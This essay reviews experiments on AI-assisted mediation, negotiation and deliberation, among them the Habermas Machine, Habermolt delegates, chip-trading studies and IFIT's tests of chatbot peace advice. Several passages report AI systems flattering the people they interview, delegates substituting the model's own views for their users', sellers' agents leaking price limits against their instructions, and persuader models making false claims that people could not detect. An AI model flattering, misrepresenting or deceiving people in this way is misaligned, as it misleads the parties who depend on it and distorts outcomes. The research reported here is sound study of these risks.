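- Z: Sixteen-year-olds should vote in local elections first, and the country should review the results before going further.

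The reward model predicts how much each member would like each draft, here on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Ana's predicted ranking is therefore X, Z, Y. Ben's is Y, Z, X, and Cara's is Z, X, Y. The machine compares the drafts in pairs. Ben and Cara both prefer Z to X, and Ana and Cara both prefer Z to Y, so Z beats both other drafts and wins. Counting first places would produce a tie, because each draft has one.

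Pairwise results can also form a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. The researchers used the Schulze method, a counting rule that can usually settle such cases. With three drafts, it effectively ignores the narrowest win.

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues described an earlier version of the system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. It combined the scores directly, and they tried several ways of doing so. A utilitarian rule adds everyone's scores. In the example, it gives X 19 points, Z 17 and Y 12, so X wins, although Ben detests it. A rule named after the philosopher John Rawls counts only the unhappiest member's score for each option, so it picks Z, whose lowest score is 3 instead of 1.

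Tessler and colleagues (2026) object that adding scores assumes one person's enthusiasm can be weighed against another's. It also rewards exaggeration. If Ana's honest score for X were 6, X would have only 15 points, and Z would win. By writing as if nothing else mattered to her, she might push the predicted score to 10 and make X win. With rankings, exaggerating wouldn't help her, because X is already at the top of her list.

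Under any of these rules, the election only finds the best draft on the list. Ben's score for Z is 3, which in a discussion about the voting age means he is mildly annoyed. If he led a militia, it would matter whether he preferred Z to fighting, but fighting isn't an option on the ballot. A designer who wanted to use the machine in an armed conflict could add "no agreement" to the list of drafts and discard any draft that any member ranked below it. The remaining drafts would correspond to the bargaining range if the predictions were right and the members were honest.

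### What happened in the groups

To compare the machine with people, the researchers asked trained lay mediators to write group statements from the same kind of private opinions. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediators' by 56% to 44%, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine produced each statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

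The machine's lead is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no critique round. Participants approved of the machine's revised statements more than its first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in, so a professional mediator with the chance to redraft might have done better than 44%. The researchers think the machine's main advantage is that it can make deliberation quick, fair and possible for large groups, rather than that it beats human mediators.

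The more important result for preventing conflict is that people changed their minds. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points during the deliberation. In one cohort, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. That is a substantial change for 15 minutes' work, though about 61% of the cohort's groups were still divided at the end.

The researchers also had some participants read one another's opinions without any mediation, and the views of these participants did not converge. So in the mediated groups, either the group statement itself moved people, or the work of criticizing and ranking it did. Politeness could explain part of the change, since people who have just helped write a joint statement may be reluctant to contradict it a few minutes later. But in surveys afterward, participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view,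 which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The machine may not have been essential to the change either. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that groups also converged when a human mediator's statement had won. Exploratory results deserve less weight than planned ones, because researchers who analyze their data in enough ways will find some pattern by chance. But if this result holds up, a good joint text helps people converge whoever writes it, and the machine's contribution is to supply such texts quickly and cheaply.

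The team then repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 ordinary people chosen to mirror the population. Views converged across groups on some topics, but not on Brexit. This is only one topic in one assembly. Still, Brexit was probably the closest thing on the agenda to a real political conflict. The country had spent years dividing into two camps over it, and most participants must have heard the arguments many times. Factions in a civil war probably resemble those camps more than they resemble people who have just begun to think about the voting age.

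### Why prediction matters more than drafting

The researchers also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see how much worse the statements became. The simulated election contributed most. Most capable LLMs can write a smooth compromise, but it is harder to predict which of 32 compromises a particular group of five people would accept. Research on a different kind of system also suggests that selection matters. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, cites a benchmark by Kaushal and Singh in which several LLMs deliberated with one another. Generating several answers and selecting the best one beat the best deliberation scheme by a factor of six and used less compute.

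Predicting people's preferences depends on having data about the relevant population. The machine's reward model was built on Chinchilla, a fairly small and already dated LLM, yet it predicted preferences better than a large, up-to-date LLM without special training, probably because it was trained on thousands of rankings by real participants. The comparison is from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about today's models. The 2,110 people who supplied the training data were British users of a crowd-work site, and too few of them were over 65. The machine did equally well with a representative British sample, which is reassuring about its use in Britain but not in other countries.

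This could be a serious obstacle for a mediator in a war. To predict which ceasefire terms the members of a militia would accept, a team would need rankings of similar texts by similar people, and few militias would supply them. Without such data, the model would have to rely on what it had learned about other people. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn of a milder form of the problem in democracies, where the reward model may mispredict the preferences of people who write in nonstandard English or struggle to put their views into words. The result can then be unfair even if the machine combines the predicted rankings fairly. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the machine's predictions so that they can correct them, and having the machine ask a question whenever its prediction for someone is uncertain.

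Minorities had at least a proportional influence on the group statements. To measure this, the researchers used an LLM to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then measured how close each group statement was to the majority's and the minority's opinions. In the first statements, influence was proportional to each side's size, so one dissenter in a group of five had about a fifth of the influence. After the critiques, the minority had more than its proportional share. This may be because dissenters have more to object to, and the machine responds to objections.

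A designer can choose how much weight a minority gets by changing the counting rule, and the right choice depends on what the minority can do if it is ignored. For a town council, proportional influence seems fair. In a peace process, a small armed faction may be able to wreck an agreement that everyone else supports, so it makes more sense to use a rule like Rawls's, which would judge an agreement by how satisfied the unhappiest party is. But that rule rewards a faction for being hard to please, so a faction that knows the rule will make itself harder to please.

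### What the experiments leave out

Participants did not have to divide anything among themselves. If the group endorsed a statement in favor of lowering the voting age to 16, no participant lost land, money or safety, and participants could change their minds without penalty. The machine therefore only had to find terms when acceptable terms existed, which is the easiest of the problems that theorists of war describe. Private information hardly mattered because participants had little reason to hide their opinions, and they made no promises that anyone could later break.

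Most of the participants were also strangers who had signed up on a website and, unlike enemies in a war, disagreed about policy but had never harmed each other. According to Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, an LLM generated the questions from a few examples, and the researchers discarded those at risk of "provoking offensive commentary" before participants saw them. This was a sensible precaution in a study of paid volunteers, but it would probably have excluded the questions that matter most in a war, such as who started it or who should go to prison for it. Practitioners have used related methods in dialogues about actual wars, where they had less choice of questions.

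The team also reported changes of view only over a single session, so we can't tell from them whether people still held their new views a month later, after talking to friends who had not taken part.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) are candid about another gap, which is that the machine assumes people write what they really think. Rankings stop Ana from exaggerating her support for X, but she can still mislead the machine about Z. If she is honest, Z wins, which is worth 5 to her. Suppose that she instead writes as if she hated trial runs, and the reward model concludes that she would rank Z last. Now X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. No win is narrower than the others, so the count ends in a three-way tie. If a lottery breaks the tie, Ana can expect

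(10 + 1 + 5) / 3 ≈ 5.3,

which is slightly more than 5. The gain is tiny, and she runs a risk of ending up with Y, so an ordinary participant would hardly bother. A government with a professional staff and months to practice would look for larger gains. Tessler and colleagues expect that people may learn to manipulate the machine after using it repeatedly, even if they have no theory of how it works.

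They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI mediation could help several states agree on the text of international regulations. The states would first have to agree to use the AI, and it might handle only the first phase, with the high-stakes details left to ordinary negotiation. That seems the right place for it, because diplomats in the first phase are often looking for acceptable language and have less to gain from deceiving one another than when they negotiate the details.

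All the figures so far come from the people who built the machine. They have published their questions and data, so others can check the analysis, but a new experiment by an independent team would be better evidence. Zaghouani has designed one that would compare trained human moderators, LLM mediation in the style of the Habermas Machine, and a system that lets people see and challenge how it used their words. The experiment would also include two stripped-down versions of that last system. It would need about 750 people and cost between $11,000 and $15,000, which many university departments could afford. It would be worth adding a second survey some weeks later and a few of the questions that DeepMind's researchers filtered out.

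### From five people to a thousand

The researchers expect the machine to be most useful in large groups, because human mediators can compete with it when combining five opinions but not a thousand. Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe the problem using a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that it is hard to have wide participation, political equality and careful deliberation all at once. Elections give everyone an equal vote but do not require voters to deliberate. Online forums are open to all and full of argument, but organized groups can dominate them. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample studies an issue and discusses it on equal terms, but only a few hundred people can take part.

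An LLM can read far more than a human mediator. The context window of the most advanced models, the amount of text they can consider at once, grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so checking the machine's output is now harder than feeding a thousand opinions into it. Nobody can easily tell whether a statement meant to reflect a thousand people contains a view that none of them expressed. The machine may also be more likely to produce short, bland statements when the group is more varied.

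Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A town could seat 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then treat each cluster of ten tables as a group and write a statement for it, and then do the same for the ten clusters. Each of the 111 statements would draw on only ten texts, which a person can check in a few minutes. Residents could trace how their table's statement changed from layer to layer.

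Like elections by district, the scheme can let a minority decide the outcome. If six votes out of ten carry a statement at every level, then 216 people out of 1,000 can carry the whole town, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters (6 × 6 × 6). Seating also affects whether a minority's view survives. If 200 dissenters are spread evenly, two sit at every table, and their view may disappear at the first step, whereas if they sit together, they fill 20 tables and their view reaches the second step intact. The machine gave minority views due weight in small groups, so the real effect might be milder than this arithmetic suggests. Even so, whoever assigns the seats would have considerable power, and in a country divided by religion or language, the factions would fight over the seating plan.

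Scale is most useful for the domestic side of a peace deal. A government could learn more about which terms its public could accept from a thousand people who have thought about the matter than from a poll.

### Delegates for people who are absent

Even with a fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website intended to remove that limit too by having an AI agent deliberate on its user's behalf. Michiel Bakker, a co-author, had also worked on the Habermas Machine.

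The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, it looks through open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes good enough. It writes an opinion, ranks the group statements other agents have proposed, and can propose its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement and repeats the count whenever an agent joins or a user changes something. Users can correct everything their agents have written. Each week, they get an email about the action an LLM judges most likely to have misrepresented them.

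The site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents when Low and colleagues examined the records. They first checked how varied the opinions were, using a similarity score on which 1 means that two texts have practically the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745. When agents interviewed their users about the topic first, the average was 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but the lack of variety was clear in one deliberation, where 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

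Neither thin notes nor a particular LLM explains the similarity of the agents' opinions well. Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of LLMs, were just as uniform. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the LLM's own view of a topic rather than its information about the user.

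Users could have corrected this, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site ever revised one. Many of the others probably never looked, since the site is meant to save people the effort, though they may have been satisfied.

In a peace process, delegates of this kind could speak for refugees or for fighters who can't safely attend. But if the underlying LLM tends to be moderate, its delegates will sound moderate even when the people they represent are not, and an agreement will seem to have support that it lacks. The leaders would find out only when their followers refused to lay down their arms. Low and colleagues similarly warn that such agents could distort democratic decisions while giving the appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might never notice.

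### Whether agreement is the right goal

Several scholars of democracy have objections to the Habermas Machine that better data would not resolve. Palomo Hernández argues that its design overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private exchange with a computer, and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. An LLM even chose the topics. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how morally inclusive it is. In a joint article that Zaghouani summarizes, Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. Some of these critics also think the machine is misnamed, because they read Habermas as saying that people need a degree of consensus before they can argue well, not that consensus is the purpose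 of arguing.

The philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra puts the complaint in more practical terms in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM). He thinks much of the value of deliberation comes from friction between people, because anger and disagreement reveal what others care about. The experiments measured whether people endorsed a statement, but not whether they came to respect or trust the other side, so Sætra can't tell whether the machine settled any disagreement or only found wording that people would endorse.

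Part of this criticism matters less for preventing wars than for democracy. A ceasefire that both sides accept saves lives even if nobody deliberated well. Meeting in person can also be dangerous or politically impossible for enemies, and private exchanges let people say things that their own side would punish. But Sætra's point about trust matters more in war. The participants in the British study never had to rely on each other afterward, whereas former enemies have to share a border or an army. Tessler and colleagues (2026), who built the machine, acknowledge that resolving a conflict may require trust and empathy more than an agreed text, and that a policy everyone supports in principle can fail in practice if people don't trust each other. On Sætra's narrower question of understanding, they can point to surveys in which participants often said they had learned about other views.

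Their main answer to the charge about consensus is that a group statement can record both agreement and disagreement, and so settle what the disagreement is about. People can then vote or bargain over what remains. They may also accept an outcome they dislike because they consider the process fair. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, for example, the United States and China set out their differences, including those over Taiwan, in separate paragraphs, and the document still became a basis for relations between them.

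The answer is convincing that a statement can record disagreement, but it doesn't establish that the machine will tend to write such statements. The machine looks for the draft that people will rank highest, so it will record a disagreement only if people prefer statements that record their disagreements. The extra influence that minorities gained after the critiques suggests that they sometimes do. To ensure that disagreements are recorded, Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a line naming the conflicts of values that remain.

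Seeking endorsement also makes statements harder to act on, as the records of Habermolt show. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, and had two LLMs judge how well each result represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's own method was the most representative, but the two judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 for being actionable, on a scale from 1 to 5. A single prompt asking an LLM to read all the opinions and be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between the two qualities, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline takes a position that some members will reject.

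The evidence from Low and colleagues is thin, since it covers only ten deliberations and the judges were two LLMs rather than people. The LLMs also disagreed sharply about how representative the specific statements were. In the comparisons that each could settle, one picked the specific statement over a plain summary 26% of the time and the other 87%. But if Low and colleagues are right, the statements that win the most support will often be too vague to serve as the terms of a treaty. They suggest letting the machine find the shared position first and then rewriting it to be more specific. The members would have to vote again on the rewritten text, and some may have endorsed the first version only because it left those details out.

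## Experiments in which people bargain or argue with AI help

People in the Habermas Machine experiments only had to reconcile their opinions. Two heirs who both want the family house can understand each other perfectly and still be in conflict. Software that helps people reconcile opinions may do little for people who are dividing something they both want, unless they are dividing several things at once.

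Suppose two roommates, Dana and Eli, disagree about quiet hours and overnight guests. Dana values getting her way on quiet hours at 7 points and on guests at 3, while Eli values quiet hours at 3 and guests at 7. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If Dana gets her way on quiet hours and Eli gets his way on guests, each gets 7, raising their total from 10 points to 14.

The trade is obvious once Dana and Eli have both shared their numbers, but Dana has a reason to hide hers. If she pretends that guests bother her as much as noise does, she can also ask Eli to clean the bathroom in return for giving way on guests. An experiment on bargaining therefore has to report how large the joint gain was, who got it, and whether anyone could hide what they wanted, as well as how often people agreed.

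### Preparing one side for the talks

Mediators often interview each side alone before the talks begin, but many skip this step for lack of time or money. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% held no substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases and 61% held none in family cases. Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus, who wrote the paper, built a program to conduct these interviews.

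The program uses one LLM for four jobs. First, it estimates the person's priorities, mood and willingness to cooperate. Second, it uses those estimates to interview the person in messages of one to three sentences, and is instructed to ask questions and not to propose solutions. Third, it checks each message before the person sees it and can send it back. Fourth, it writes a report for a human mediator. It has no information about what the other side wants, so it can't find a trade like Dana and Eli's, but a mediator could run it with every party at the same time.

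Bergen and Kraus tested an AI mediator on 38 students, who each played a roommate in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the program for 8 to 10 minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the program and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose in both groups. Only the human mediators significantly raised the students' confidence in their own negotiating, and neither kind of mediator made them feel more ready to understand the other side. The program inferred what the students wanted with 36% less error than the human mediators did.

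It also flattered them. About 37% of its messages contained some affirmation, against 19% of the humans'. On average, students who had talked to the program rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. The groups were small enough for this to be chance. If the effect is real, it would be a serious fault in a peace process, because a leader would be less willing to compromise after a program had affirmed his demands.

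Bergen and Kraus then told the program to challenge vague answers and unrealistic hopes, and tried it on 22 more students. The share of messages containing affirmation fell to 17%. Trust no longer rose significantly, perhaps because the group was small or because people like being flattered. It is unclear from the results whether these students also became more flexible.

None of the students went on to negotiate, and the other two roommates were fictional. The program was instructed not to introduce itself as an AI, but to confirm that it was one if asked. The trust ratings may therefore be weak evidence of how much people would trust a mediator they knew was a machine.

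### A mediator in the middle of a quarrel

Hale and Gratch tested their AI mediator, which calmed disputants better than novice human mediators did, in live disputes. Each of the 164 participants played an online seller, and an LLM played a customer who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. In the scenario, the two had already posted hostile reviews of each other. Sellers divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered to them. They received $3.50, plus a bonus of up to $3 if they got what they valued, but no bonus if either side walked away.

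One of the parties walked away from 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting the gap between the AI and no mediator would take about 800 disputes in each group, and Hale and Gratch had 55 and 59.

The AI's possible advantage in joint gains appeared in disputes where the two sides had different priorities, as Dana and Eli do. In those disputes, human sellers scored significantly more points with an AI mediator than with a human one. The customer's improvement was not significant, but the two estimates are too close to show that the AI favored sellers. For this result, Hale and Gratch compared only the two kinds of mediator, so we can't tell whether the AI helped more than having no mediator, and some of the novice human mediators may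 have done harm.

The AI proposed a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators. In one dispute, for example, it offered a choice between a full refund if the customer returned the jersey and a partial refund if he kept it. A human mediator told the parties that they would both have to make some compromises. But both kinds of mediator could see each side's points, so neither had to find out what a disputant was hiding. The AI used this information well, but a mediator in a serious conflict would seldom have it.

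*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment with the same quarrel in which people played both disputants and the mediator. It compares what novice mediators did in 98 disputes with what an LLM would have done at the same points. Closer matches were associated with better results, both in agreements and in how the disputants felt. This is only a correlation, and easy disputes could produce it without any skill on the mediator's part. If a calm conversation needs no intervention, the LLM and a sensible novice will both stay quiet, and the parties will probably settle anyway.

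The same researchers had an LLM read 1,782 recorded disputes and rate, after each exchange, how much the parties needed a mediator. Its average rating was 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that failed and 3.2 in those the parties settled. The averages include the last exchanges, when it may have been obvious to anyone that the dispute would fail, but a program that detected trouble could still help a human mediator running several conversations at once.

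Confidentiality makes real legal disputes harder to study. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) used 50 written scenarios instead. Evaluators rated the LLMs' messages at least as good as those written by humans in 84% of cases, but no disputant responded to them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, give privacy as one reason for simulating the disputants too.

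### Handing the bargaining to a machine

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied bargaining in which people could hide what they wanted. In groups of three, 243 people traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and each player knew only their own values. On top of a $10 fee, players received a bonus based on how much value they gained by trading, which averaged $4.50.

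Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on the move a player had planned. A delegate made the player's move, and the player could not veto it. Players could always act without the AI.

Zhu and colleagues measured joint gain as the share of the largest possible total gain that each group achieved. Groups without AI had reached 54% in an earlier experiment with 216 people, described in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, the coach about 3 and the advisor less than 1. Even the delegate's gain is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to bargain with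 or without AI.

Players accepted 48% of the trades proposed in games with the delegate, compared with 44% with the advisor and 51% with the coach. The limited gain came from better trades, not more frequent agreement. The delegate did not seem to exploit people who bargained for themselves. Players who never used it for a proposal gained slightly more than those who did, but they had chosen to play that way and may have been better bargainers.

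When asked which kind of help they would want next time, 44% of players chose the advisor and 19% the delegate. Foreign ministries would presumably prefer the advisor too, since few would let a program concede territory without being able to veto it. The advisor's result is therefore the relevant one for them, and it is close to zero. Players changed 29% of the offers the advisor drafted, more often making the trade smaller than larger. But they had only 60 seconds for each turn, and the AI took about 10 of those. Diplomats with a week to study a draft might benefit more from it.

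A delegate also has to keep its side's secrets. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that several small LLMs playing sellers often disclosed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. Newer models may do this less often, but a government would want proof of that, since it could not take back a limit its delegate had revealed.

### Politer arguments about guns

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a much more modest kind of help, suggestions for rewording messages. The experiment, run in October 2022, paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online conversations. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early LLM, offered one person three rewordings of a message before they sent it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. The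 writer could send any of them, edit them or keep the original.

Writers accepted two thirds of the suggestions. The partners of writers who received at least one suggestion, whether or not the writer used it, rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary conversations did, and scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect their opponents' views. The writers also became more respectful, but did not rate the conversation more highly. Neither writers nor their partners changed their minds about guns more than people in ordinary conversations did. Argyle and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to show that AI could improve an argument without taking part in it. They contacted the participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the benefits lasted.

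Later experiments have given the AI a larger part. In Hale and Gratch's dispute experiment, it joins the conversation and proposes terms. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants argued about politics with a chatbot instead of a person, and the chatbot tried either to win or to find common ground. This may be good practice for talking to a real opponent, but it can't reassure that opponent, who takes no part in the conversation. Other researchers have dropped Argyle and colleagues' restraint altogether and measured how well an AI can change people's minds.

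### Persuasion and the neutral mediator

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and humans competed to persuade people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Members of the British public rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and rated it again. The debaters shifted ratings by about 8 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

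The AI was also better at raising money. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that once collected for the same charity raised them by 7 pence. Among people whom the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a temporary effect can matter in a negotiation, because a negotiator has to stay persuaded only until she signs the agreement.

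This is awkward for AI mediation because mediators persuade people too. A good one may tell a party in private that its demand is hopeless. In the first example from the theory of war, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. A program that talks A down to 0.52 prevents the war but gives B nearly everything there was to bargain over. One that talks B into conceding 0.68 also prevents the war but gives nearly everything to A. The two programs would score the same in an experiment that counts agreements. In caucus, neither side hears what the mediator tells the other, so neither can check whether the mediator pressed both equally hard.

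Disputants also cannot rely on their own sense of whether somebody is misleading them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims and true ones were about equally persuasive. These results make it less reassuring that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments said they had almost never felt unwanted pressure.

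The company that supplies an AI could also tilt a negotiation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equally good systems, the supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. Giving each government its own AI adviser is therefore a weaker remedy for distrust of a shared mediator, because both might buy from the same company.

People without their own AI assistant may also doubt an AI mediator's neutrality, even when its interventions are meant only to help. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 students tried an AI mediator in a scripted disagreement. They valued it as neutral when it organized the discussion, but the more actively an AI guided or challenged the team, the more its neutrality came into question. That is a problem for a mediator like Hale and Gratch's, whose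 main strength seems to be proposing terms.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested one safeguard. They made an AI match the debaters by writing messages of about 50 words and waiting about 90 seconds before sending them. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage, but it was still as persuasive as the debaters, who by then had practiced against the AI that beat them. The limit also reduced how much people felt they had learned. The limit would be less useful in diplomacy, where officials exchange long documents and have days to read them.

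Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not protect them from being persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Knowing about the issue offers a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

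Argyle and colleagues' design is more promising. Their program could reword a message but was not supposed to change its meaning, and the writer decided what to send. The researchers checked afterward that the topics had stayed the same and that opinions on guns had not shifted. These safeguards would not keep a mediator that proposes terms from influencing the result. Its developers could still test it for bias by running the same dispute many times with the parties' names swapped, to see whether the terms improve for whichever side is called Russia, for example.

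### Bluffing, unequal power and walking away

Disputants had little to gain from bluffing the mediator in most of these experiments. Hale and Gratch's mediators could read the sellers' preferences, and sellers earned their bonus by getting what they had said they wanted. The chip traders had secrets but no mediator. Casella and colleagues tested a computer mediator with people who could profit by bluffing, and it made them more honest but no more peaceful. We don't yet know whether an LLM that can ask follow-up questions would do better.

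Power was also more equal than it usually is between states or armed factions. Walking away from the quarrel over the jersey left both sides with no points, and refusing to trade chips left every player with what they already had. In the example from the theory of war, by contrast, fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and A can use that difference to threaten B. Zhu and colleagues also gave every member of a group access to the same AI, so we can't infer from their results what happens when one government has a much better model than its rival, the situation that Hackenburg and colleagues' findings make most worrying.

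Participants had no way to hurt the other side if a negotiation failed. The most a seller could lose was $3, yet 53% of the disputes ended with someone walking away. Perhaps $3 was too little to make people set aside their pride, in which case people with more to lose would settle more often. Or anger may outweigh material interest even in an invented quarrel, in which case the AI's ability to calm people could matter a good deal in a real one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone played for the same small sum.

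Ethics boards would forbid an experiment with real violence, but researchers could reproduce its incentives. They could privately tell each player whether they are strong or weak, let either player end the talks by seizing part of the other's bonus, and destroy some of the money whenever that happens. An LLM would mediate half of the disputes, and the rest would have no mediator. The researchers would need about 1,600 two-person disputes to detect a difference in peaceful settlements as small as the one Hale and Gratch observed between their AI mediator and no mediator. At the rates Hale and Gratch paid, participants would cost at most about $21,000.

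## Tests of AI models on peace advice and simulated crises

Experiments with human disputants are slow and expensive, so many researchers test the models without them. They score the advice a model writes about a war, or have other models play the disputants.

Some of these tests measure advice and others measure mediation, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. An adviser, unlike a mediator, works for one party and may rightly help it get a larger share of what is in dispute. Most tests set in wars make the model an adviser or put it in command of a country, while tests of mediators mostly involve quarrels between neighbors or between strangers online.

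### Advice for people in conflict zones

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) is an international organization that works on peace negotiations. For *AI on the Frontline* (2025), a study by Nathalie Bussemaker and Mark Freeman, IFIT wrote three requests for help based on its own projects in Mexico, Sudan and Syria and sent them to six free chatbots: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Claude (Sonnet), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Grok (3), DeepSeek (V3) and Mistral's Le Chat.

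Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored the 18 answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They used ten criteria, such as whether the model asked about the user's goals and whether it warned of risks. For each criterion, a "strong yes" added 10 points, a "yes" added 5, a "no" added none, and a "strong no" subtracted 5. The pass mark was 50, which an answer could reach with a "yes" on all ten criteria or with a "strong yes" on five and a "no" on the other five.

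No model passed IFIT's test in 2025 or when IFIT repeated it a year later with the same three scenarios. The average score rose from 26.7 to 37.1, according to IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026).

| Chatbot | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
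| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |

In 2025, the models' main fault was giving detailed advice before finding out about the situation. IFIT's *From Prompt to Peace* (2025) gives them an average of 0.1 out of 10 for asking about the user's goals, 0.2 for asking about the context and 2.2 for warning of risks. The only question several models asked was whether the user would like a draft statement or manifesto. One recommended contacting Arab, Christian and Turkmen leaders in Aleppo without asking whether that was safe. Another encouraged a civic leader to "stay visible, organised, and persistent" without mentioning that being visible in a war zone can get a person killed. The models scored highest, at 5.7, on prioritising local solutions.

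IFIT blames much of this on system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. The researchers couldn't change those, so they added a paragraph of instructions to the start of the Syrian and Mexican requests and sent them to the same six models again. IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI’s Main Weaknesses* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 17.3 points. ChatGPT reached 59.7 and DeepSeek 50.3, and the other four still failed.

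One paragraph of instructions therefore raised the score more than a year of new models did. But IFIT based the paragraph on its scoring criteria, so the models were told what the scorers were looking for. The retest also left out Sudan, while the earlier scores covered all three countries. Omitting Sudan can't explain the whole gain. The score for asking about context rose from 0.18 to 4.65, and even if every model had received the lowest possible score on Sudan the first time, the other two scenarios would have averaged less than 2.8. The models evidently could ask sensible questions but didn't unless told to. A frightened person in Aleppo is unlikely to know that they need to be told, which is a good argument for IFIT's proposal that the companies put such instructions in their system prompts.

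The scores of individual chatbots are less reliable than the averages. Each total is based on three answers, and an LLM can answer the same question quite differently on another day. A drop of about 22 points on just one answer would be enough to explain Gemini's fall from first place to fifth. The general improvement is less likely to be due to chance, since five of the six chatbots improved.

IFIT did not give the same requests to human experts, so it is also hard to judge how bad a score of 37 is. A careful mediator who received the message from Aleppo might reply with only questions. That reply could earn full marks on the two criteria that reward asking questions and none on the other eight, for a score of 20. A fairer test would let the conversation continue for several turns, so that a model could ask first and advise later. Scorers would still judge whether the advice followed good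 practice, not whether it helped anyone who took it.

### Drafting a peace for Ukraine

*Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes how researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, had an LLM draft agreements to end the war between Russia and Ukraine. They gave it access to 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. For each question, a search program picked out the relevant passages, and the LLM wrote its answer from them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes an LLM less likely to invent facts.

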